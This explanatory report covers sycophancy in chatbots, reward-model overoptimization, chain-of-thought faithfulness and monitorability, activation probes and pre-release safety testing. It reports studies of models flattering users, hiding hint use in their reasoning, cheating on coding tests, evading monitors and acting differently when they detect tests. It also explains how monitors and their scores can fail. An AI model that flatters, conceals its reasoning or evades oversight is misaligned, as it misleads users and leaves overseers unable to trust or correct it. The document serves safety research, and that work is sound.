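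The A/B test figures deserved less trust than they got. The test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the update to earn thumbs-up ratings. A good result showed that the training had worked, but was weak evidence that the answers were better. The Aeroperu pilots had the same problem when the controller read them altitudes that came from their own faulty instruments. The testers' impressions were vague but did not depend on the thumbs ratings.

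The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

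OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. The company said it would also add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time to see which mattered.

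### How far a reward model can be pushed

Three years earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured what happens when a developer optimizes too strongly for an imperfect reward model's scores. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then selected answers by the smaller models' scores while tracking the large model's scores.

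The simplest way to select is best-of-*n* sampling. The chatbot writes *n* answers to the same question, and the software keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The larger *n* is, the further the chosen answers move from what the chatbot would normally write. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this distance, and for best-of-*n* sampling it is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

using natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward followed a simple formula when they wrote it in terms of *d*, the square root of this divergence:

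*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

The coefficient *α* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *β* sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With invented coefficients *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.15, the peak is at *d* = 2, where the divergence is 4 and *n* is about 148.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
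| 16 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing from four answers captures almost two-thirds of the possible gain. Choosing from 60,000 is hardly better than choosing from four, and choosing from 24 million gives no gain. The reward model's predicted score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score would see steady progress.

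Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different curve, *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), which also rises and then falls. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarizing text, reinforcement learning could typically reach a divergence of about 10 before true quality began to drop.

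Random errors in the scores would make the gain smaller than predicted, but under simple assumptions they would not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which selection pushes the system outside its normal operating range. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length, and strong selection then produces answers that are much too long.

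Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so optimizing hard against them reduced the true reward less. More ratings also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted little better than chance. Penalizing divergence from the starting model, a common safeguard, did not measurably improve the true reward at a given divergence. The penalty worked much like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. They expected more from collecting fresh ratings during training and fitting a new reward model to them, much as plant operators recalibrate a soft sensor when conditions change.

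Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimize too, with the same rise and fall, and that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

How far a developer can safely go also depends on the number of ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as

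√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the divergence, equal to *d*². Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, the ratings contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimization only adds risk. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward grew closely in line with √log *M*. That is very slow growth. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, doubling it would mean going from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

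All of these experiments treat the rater's choice as correct, whether the rater is a large reward model or another AI system. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because real raters may choose answers that only appear to give them what they want. Studying flattery therefore requires experiments with people.

### Whether people rate flattery higher

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

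Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. These experiments compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the same chatbot, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly flattering and one to be strongly flattering. They gave the fourth no added instructions, to include the chatbot's ordinary behaviour. Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

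People rated the accurate version lowest, giving it an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on five-point scales, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. But neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the chatbot did it, because the instructions changed both.

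Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that extra flattery slightly lowered users' ratings of a chatbot. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing a sum with a stranger. Before some decisions, participants chatted with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. They rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. These differences are tiny, but they don't support the idea that users always want more flattery.

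The three studies are consistent if approval rises as a chatbot becomes less critical, then levels off near the level of criticism typical of ordinary chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have tuned their models to that level. The GPT-4o update shows that a company can still go past it, since the trial users seemed to like a version that OpenAI withdrew days later.

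Ratings from ordinary use raise a similar concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that the researchers classed as having moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because people may bring different problems to those conversations, but it uses the kind of data that developers might train on.

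### What flattery does to judgement

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were in the right. The average difference on a seven-point scale was about two points in the first experiment, which used imagined disputes, and one point in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the live chats. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

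Neither changing the tone from warm to neutral nor telling people that the reply came from a human significantly changed these effects. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as objective or fair. This seriously weakens ratings as a safeguard, because people who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have no reason to mark it down.

Flattery can also keep people from discovering a mistake. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Those who used an ordinary chatbot rarely found the rule but became more confident, much like those whose chatbot was told to supply examples that confirmed their guess. Of those shown random examples that fitted the true rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share in the ordinary chatbot group.

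In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems, most participants could not tell a more sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one, and they rated both equally helpful. One participant gave a chatbot a low reliability rating because it said the problem was overfitting and the participant still disagreed. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to penalize contradicting users.

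The results of Conlon and Schwardmann's study are more favourable. Without a chatbot, people who initially leaned in opposite directions made final choices about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth, even though 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. On questions with a correct answer, it also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

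This is probably because the other 38% of the arguments contained points people had overlooked. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77% and the moderating effect almost disappeared. Flattery therefore made the chatbot less helpful, but an ordinary chatbot was still better than none.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. The decisions also differed, since a quarrel with a friend involves people's view of themselves more than a forecast of company earnings does. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm in personal disputes like these. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their four versions in how often people changed their opinions, or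 in the quality of emails that another 198 people wrote with the chatbot's feedback.

### How models score on flattery

Sycophancy was still common in 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant upward trend since 2024. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on Reddit disputes in which the community had blamed the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

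Naveed and Fain's tests of GPT-5.4-mini show how much of this a developer can change with instructions alone:

| Measure | Told to prioritize accuracy | Ordinary | Told to flatter strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated view on questions about language research (50% is neutral) | 55% | 72% | 90% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 20% | 50% | 72% |
| Sides with both people in the same dispute | 19% | 25% | 63% |
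| Gives the correct answer after repeated pressure to change it | 82% | 60% | 9% |

All the versions scored between 53% and 55% on neutral questions with no pressure from a user, so the differences were not due to knowledge. A low score on one measure does not guarantee a low score on another. A developer who tracked only resistance to pressure would miss that the ordinary version gave more favourable feedback on work that users said they liked. It did so in 95% of the comparisons that were not ties, a higher rate than either flattering version.

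OpenAI has committed to testing for sycophancy before release, which means using measurements like these alongside approval. People can also provide such measurements if researchers ask them about the chatbot's behavior instead of whether they liked it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Their ratings of uncritical agreement separated highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones by more than two standard deviations.

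Sycophancy scores, which are often assigned by another AI model, are also proxies. A chatbot trained to score well on questions where the user is always wrong might learn to contradict every user. A sound test also needs cases where the user is right or gives the chatbot a good reason to change its answer.

### Approval as one signal among several

Developers still have reason to listen to their users. Even after the failed update, OpenAI called thumbs data "often useful", because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. Approval also tracks some real improvements. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, rating it 0.18 points more useful. They were also more likely to ask for a chatbot's help on tasks where they later found it useful. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, moderate selection by an imperfect signal produced most of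 the benefit.

How developers combine the signals matters as much as which ones they choose. In a weighted sum, a high enough approval score can offset a poor score on any other signal, which is how the flattering answer won in the earlier example. A developer could instead require a score of at least 0.7 on the primary signal and use approval only to choose among the answers that pass. The flattering answer, at 0.6, would then be rejected however much people liked it. This works only if flattery lowers the primary score.

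In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Ratings collected later can catch problems that take time to appear, such as a travel plan that fails on the second day. They help less with the advice about the sister, because a user who never apologizes may never learn that an apology would have worked, and may stay satisfied with the chatbot. Counting how often people come back would be even worse, since participants in the live chats were more willing to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to repair the relationship.

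For such questions, developers need a reference measurement that does not depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot. Experiments like those of Cheng and colleagues can provide one by randomly assigning people to different versions and recording what they then decide or write. These experiments are far too slow to score every answer during training, but a company could run one before a major release, as a chemical plant occasionally sends a sample to the laboratory to check a soft sensor that it reads every minute.

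## Reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing

Most leading AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers can often read this text to learn why a model responded as it did, such as why a chatbot took a user's side, and to look for signs of mistakes or bad intent. There is far too much for people to read it all, so a second model, called a monitor, reads it and flags suspicious passages for staff.

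A model produces its answer through billions of arithmetic operations that nobody can follow directly, so people use its written reasoning as a proxy for that computation. The reasoning can reveal what the model's actions may not, such as whether it did badly on a safety test because it lacked the skill or because it was holding back. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in the Hugging Face hacking incident, if the monitoring had been running at the time.

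A model's written reasoning is linked to its computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the usual design each token gets one pass through a fixed number of layers. A calculation that needs more steps than one pass allows has to continue through the text, because the next pass can build on what the model has already written. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that the text should contain the steps that matter to the answer, because reinforcement learning favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a high-scoring one.

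### Faithful text and monitorable text

Written reasoning is faithful if it describes what really drove the model's answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict the model's behaviour well enough. Reasoning can have one property without the other. Suppose a model has to repair a program and writes that it will just make the tests pass. If the decision to cheat was already fixed in the network before the model wrote that sentence, the sentence did not produce the decision, and the text is unfaithful in a strict sense. The monitor still catches the cheating. Another model might record every step accurately in a shorthand that no monitor understands, so its reasoning would be faithful but not monitorable.

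*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two links, each with its own limits. The first runs from the model's computation to its written reasoning, and the second runs from that reasoning to the monitor.

Davies and Bearman describe three ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three. First, the model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Experimenters can detect this by introducing something that could sway the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Second, the model may need the extra computation that writing provides, even though the words do not reflect that computation. Experimenters test for this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer gets worse. Third, the exact wording may carry information that a reader would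 not notice, in which case rewording the text should make the model perform worse.

### Planting a hint

The best-known measurements of faithfulness come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who planted hints in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) summarizes their results in *Lie to Me* and repeats the test on other models.

The experimenters first ask the model a question with no hint. Suppose it picks A. They then ask the same question with a hint that points to C, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the hint probably changed its answer, and they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness score is the share of these switched answers where the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

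Chen and colleagues gave models six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a visual pattern and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length alone does not show that the reasoning includes what influenced the answer. After reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

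Young put 498 questions to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered every question seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those with a hint. When a hint changed the answer, how often the model acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5%.

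Reading only the final answer can miss information that appears in the reasoning. In a simple keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers.

The test's results also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall acknowledgment rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a user's suggestion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The 12.9-point difference is too small to explain the 50-point spread between models, but it makes small differences between studies meaningless unless they used the same classifier.

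*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the method, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to reconsider option C and find a good argument for it, and the text would then contain the argument that decided the model's answer. The objection is fair for questions with real arguments on both sides, but weaker where the hinted answer is wrong and the model answered correctly without the hint.

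How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds for other models, a monitor looking for misconduct might do much better than the average scores suggest.

### How well a monitor can predict behaviour

OpenAI's evaluations of December 2025 measure monitorability directly. A model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the experimenters compare that answer with the known truth. The suite has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, and the truth is established in three ways. In some evaluations, the experimenters change one thing in the environment, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change affected the model's answer. Others use mathematics problems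 with only a few possible routes to the solution, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the route the model took. The rest concern a property of the output that a program can check, such as whether the model's code cheats.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the suite, propose a score that combines two rates. The first is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches, and the second is the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. The score is their product:

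score = (share caught) × (share cleared).

A monitor that flags everything catches 100% and clears none, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a monitor that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

OpenAI found that most of the leading models were fairly monitorable by this measure. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. The main exception was a sycophancy task, where monitorability was very low. Sycophancy may therefore be one of the hardest behaviors to detect from written reasoning.

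Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a small model allowed to reason at length could nearly match a large one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. Using the small model this way takes more computing and loses a little capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Follow-up questions also helped. When the experimenters asked a model afterwards whether it had used the hint, its new reasoning often contained information that the first text had left out. The model's answers helped less than its reasoning.

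Even a monitor with a high score can raise mostly false alarms, because misconduct is rare in ordinary use. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad responses and clears 99% of harmless ones, for a score of 0.94. If one response in 10,000 is bad, then a million responses include 100 bad ones. The monitor catches 95 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless responses, so only about one alarm in 106 is real. Somebody has to review the alarms, or a second check that takes more resources has to sort them.

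OpenAI acknowledges that its tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognize them as tests. As models behave better, the tests also yield fewer cases of misconduct to base measurements on. In April 2026 OpenAI released much of the data and code so that other developers could report comparable figures.

### When a task is too hard to do silently

Researchers at Google DeepMind led by Scott Emmons argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning reveals more on hard tasks than on easy ones. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, because it can reach an easy answer in a single pass and then write any justification. If a task needs more steps than one pass can hold, the model has to do some of the work in the text. Serious misconduct usually takes planning and calculation, they argued, so it should leave a trace that a monitor could catch.

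They tested the argument on Gemini models with two kinds of hint. A simple hint stated the wrong answer, while a complex hint gave a rule for computing it. As a simplified example, a complex hint might point to the option whose number is the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 4. Since 17 × 23 = 391, the remainder is 3 and the hint points to the third option. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They followed complex hints only slightly more often than chance would predict, and when they did, their reasoning often showed that they had used the hint.

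Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly, so that it wouldn't follow a hint just because it didn't know the answer. They also corrected for chance by subtracting how often the model picked the hinted option when there was no hint. For example, if a model picks that option on 5% of questions without a hint, and with the hint picks it on 25% of questions without mentioning the hint, its excess of concealed following is 20 percentage points.

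For simple hints, the excess ranged from 3 points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-122B still had an excess of 17 points, but it had received a different kind of complex hint.

The fall may have occurred because the models cannot work out a complex hint silently, or because they are less inclined to follow a hint they have to work out. Dhoot and colleagues say their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 provides the clearest evidence for the argument, because it still often followed complex hints and almost always disclosed doing so.

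They also measured how much each model needs written reasoning to work out a hint, by comparing its accuracy with reasoning to its accuracy when it must answer at once. When multiplying large numbers, reasoning raised accuracy by 44 to 56 points for GPT-5.5 but by at most 12 points for Opus 4.8. A task that one model can do only with written reasoning may therefore be easy for another to do without it, so researchers have to test each model to find which tasks require written reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues conclude that a safety argument based on this effect cannot carry over from one model to the next.

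The models usually mentioned the more complex hints even when they didn't need to. That is reassuring for now, but it would be more secure if they had to write their reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, distinguishes a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so, and notes that tests of faithfulness do not tell the two apart. The next round of training can remove the tendency, but the need comes from a limit on what the model can do in one pass, and it lasts until the model improves or its design changes.

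Training can noticeably change how openly a model's written reasoning discloses that it followed a hint. Dhoot and colleagues tested simple hints on four published stages of one model, OLMo-3. After training on worked examples, the model followed hints most often but was also the most open about it. Its reasoning often derived the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and described switching to the hinted answer. After further training on preferences between answers, the model followed hints less often but concealed them more, tending to argue for the hinted answer as if it had reached it independently. The last stage, reinforcement learning, did not restore the openness.

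### Reasoning that a model need not write

The newest models can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI ran its December 2025 tests and some newer ones, using its own GPT-5.6 Sol as a strong monitor. When the monitor read only the reasoning, it did worse at monitoring Astra than at monitoring GPT-5.6 Sol itself for most lengths of text.

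Most of the gap arises because Astra writes less. Its reasoning is shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to omit the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared reasoning texts of the same length, the gap largely closed in several environments but remained in others. For example, when a health question included the patient's own opinion, that opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers, however, mentioned such influences more often than its predecessor's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better than before, but one that read everything still generally did worse.

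The models' wording also mattered. In a set of impossible programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol would describe a trick as getting around the restriction, while Astra often described the same sort of trick as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but the effect on the monitor is similar.

OpenAI also tested Astra with written reasoning switched off and found that it could do far more than earlier models, even on tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and couldn't work through the problem in its answer. Britain's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of tasks Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer this mode to users, but the ability means Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning in any mode. Astra also sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to.

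A model's design may affect how much of its reasoning appears in writing. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique improved the model's performance but left less of its thinking visible. According to Davies and Bearman, press reports describe a "looped transformer", which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. If a task takes 60 steps and each pass can do 10, the model needs six passes and must write down its intermediate work five times. If looping lets each pass do 40 steps, the model needs only two passes and writes down its intermediate work once.

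A model can write less reasoning without a new design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models also did more without written reasoning when their base model had lower perplexity, meaning it was less uncertain about the next piece of text. Lowering perplexity is one of the main reasons developers pay to train larger models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gives further evidence for this relation and asks every leading developer to publish it for its own models.

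In the same study, OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling its written reasoning when asked. OpenAI calls this ability, and the ability to do tasks without written reasoning, "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. A model that can control its reasoning may never do so to mislead anyone. OpenAI still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. In December 2025, it had reported that reinforcement learning did not materially harm monitorability in two large training runs, but warned that this might change at greater scale.

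Other developers describe a milder version of the trend. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as calling Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, although its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better than a predecessor at controlling its reasoning, but its audits found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. OpenAI's next release was harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to its system card, which thezvi quotes in the newsletter article *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

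### Keeping the monitor out of training

Rewarding or penalizing a model for the text that monitors read can make that text less informative. Developers who want the model's reasoning to remain a useful signal therefore reward only its results. OpenAI did not keep its training and monitoring signals separate in this way when it tested a GPT-4o update that flattered users, because the test relied on the same kind of user ratings that the update's training had rewarded.

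Developers who refrain from training on a model's written reasoning can't train away objectionable content that appears there. The reasoning also sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. This is one reason developers are reluctant to publish it in raw form.

A model's written reasoning may become a less reliable signal even if developers avoid putting direct pressure on it during training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra became better at controlling it as training went on. The company is still looking for the cause.

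In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a middle course, in which developers train the reasoning to be informative without using any monitor's verdicts. They reward a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. This quantity, called mutual information, is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose a model gives an unsafe response half the time, so a reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the response will be unsafe. If the reasoning lets the reader predict this with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning carries 0.53 bits of information.

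Bakker and Anwar tried this method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of other training, and all three became easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. However, the method puts training pressure on the text, and it would still need testing in much larger models under long training.

A developer also needs to notice when the text begins to deteriorate. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a language model to grade reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). They checked the grader on samples of reasoning that they had deliberately damaged. Good grades do not show that the text is faithful, since a made-up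 justification can be clear and complete.

### Reading the network's internal state

Developers can measure a model's computation even when it writes nothing. At every layer, the network represents the text it is processing as thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small formula that uses these numbers to estimate some property, such as whether the model is giving a false answer despite having information that shows it is false.

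To build one, researchers collect cases where they know the truth, such as a thousand honest answers and a thousand deliberately false ones. They record the activations *h* for each and fit a weight for every number:

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

The formula that converts a difference between two reward-model scores into a probability also converts *s* into one. For example, if there are only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1, and *b* = −0.5, then *s* is 2 and the estimated probability is 88%. Researchers then test the probe on known cases they didn't use to fit it.

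Probes of a model's activations can reveal things that its written reasoning does not. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that used probes to show that models settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still deciding. Young cites other work in which the activations contained information, missing from the written reasoning, about whether an answer was correct.

A probe's calibration and operating range are both hard to establish. The known cases used to calibrate it are usually staged. A model that gives a false answer because an experimenter asked for one may be in a different internal state from a model that misleads a user without being told to, and nobody has a large collection of unstaged cases to calibrate on. The probe may also have picked up some other difference between the false answers and the honest ones. If most of the false answers were about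 history and most of the honest ones about science, the probe may be detecting the topic instead of dishonesty.

The chance that an answer is false also depends on how common false answers are. The 88% in the example assumes that half of all answers are false, as in the calibration set. If only one in 1,000 is false in ordinary use, and nothing else changes, the same reading corresponds to a chance of about 0.7%. Further training can also cause drift by shifting the activations while the probe's weights stay the same. The developer therefore has to check the probe against new answers known to be true or false after each update, as a plant does with its soft sensors.

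Finally, information can be present in the activations without affecting what the model does. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations in the direction that the probe measures and see whether the behaviour changes. Other interpretability methods rely on the same check. Many split the activations into components that each seem to respond to one idea. Researchers name each component based on the passages that activate it most strongly, then turn it up or down to see whether the output changes as the name implies. The name may still be wrong for weaker activations, which often occur in quite different passages.

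OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the reasoning, and says its monitorability tests could be used to compare the two. Using both would give developers different kinds of instruments, unlike the identical airspeed probes on Air France 447. If the reasoning text is empty, a text monitor can't work, but an activation probe still has something to measure. The two methods are not fully independent, though. If a developer uses a text monitor's verdicts to label the cases for a probe, the probe will learn to miss what the monitor misses. And in Bakker and Anwar's experiments, the same training improved the predictions of both monitors and probes, so other training could presumably make both worse.

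### What developers have promised

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls preserving the monitorability of written reasoning "a core goal of the research program". The system card commits the company to maintaining monitorability, but adds that this could come from activations or other methods, so it does not promise to keep the reasoning readable. It also states that OpenAI will not accept further decline in monitorability beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models are well aligned. It gives no figure for that limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the later decline in GPT-6.2 Astra came close to it.

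Most of the disclosures Davies and Bearman found from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are measurements or conditional offers of access. Google DeepMind has said it may give outside evaluators raw reasoning for a specific purpose, and Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share details of a model's architecture when they are highly relevant to risk. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies develop and publish monitorability tests. It describes models' written reasoning as a fragile signal that future development choices could easily destroy.

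Each developer may hesitate to make sacrifices for readable reasoning if competitors do not, and Davies and Bearman hope that publishing comparable figures would help. They ask developers for five things: outside access to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, a legibility score, results on several tests of faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and how much monitoring improves when monitors read the reasoning as well as the actions. At least one of the three companies has reported something on each, but none has reported on all five, and the companies use different tests. Davies and Bearman concede that publicity may not be enough, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, drew heavy criticism for it and released the model anyway.

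## Testing AI models before release to predict their behaviour in use

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before the public has used it, so they put it in staged situations and count how often it behaves badly. The *System Card* (2025) that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a typical example. In it, the model plays a company's assistant that has been giving the company's private techniques to students. It learns from emails that an inspection is coming and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

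The target quantity is how often the model will misbehave among millions of users, and the proxy is how often it misbehaves in test scenarios. The proxy predicts the target only under several assumptions. The scenarios have to resemble the situations that arise in use, including those that no tester would think of. The model's behaviour has to stay the same after release, even though developers keep changing its instructions and tools. The model also must not act differently when it identifies a situation as a test. As Anthropic points out, engineers who crash-test cars can usually take this last assumption for granted. It failed for the regulators who tested Volkswagen's diesels, because the cars were programmed to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

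### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model goes through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 1 in 1,000.

A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would fail about 1,000 times in a million. A common rule of thumb estimates the highest plausible failure rate, when testing finds no failures, as three divided by the number of trials. By that rule, ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

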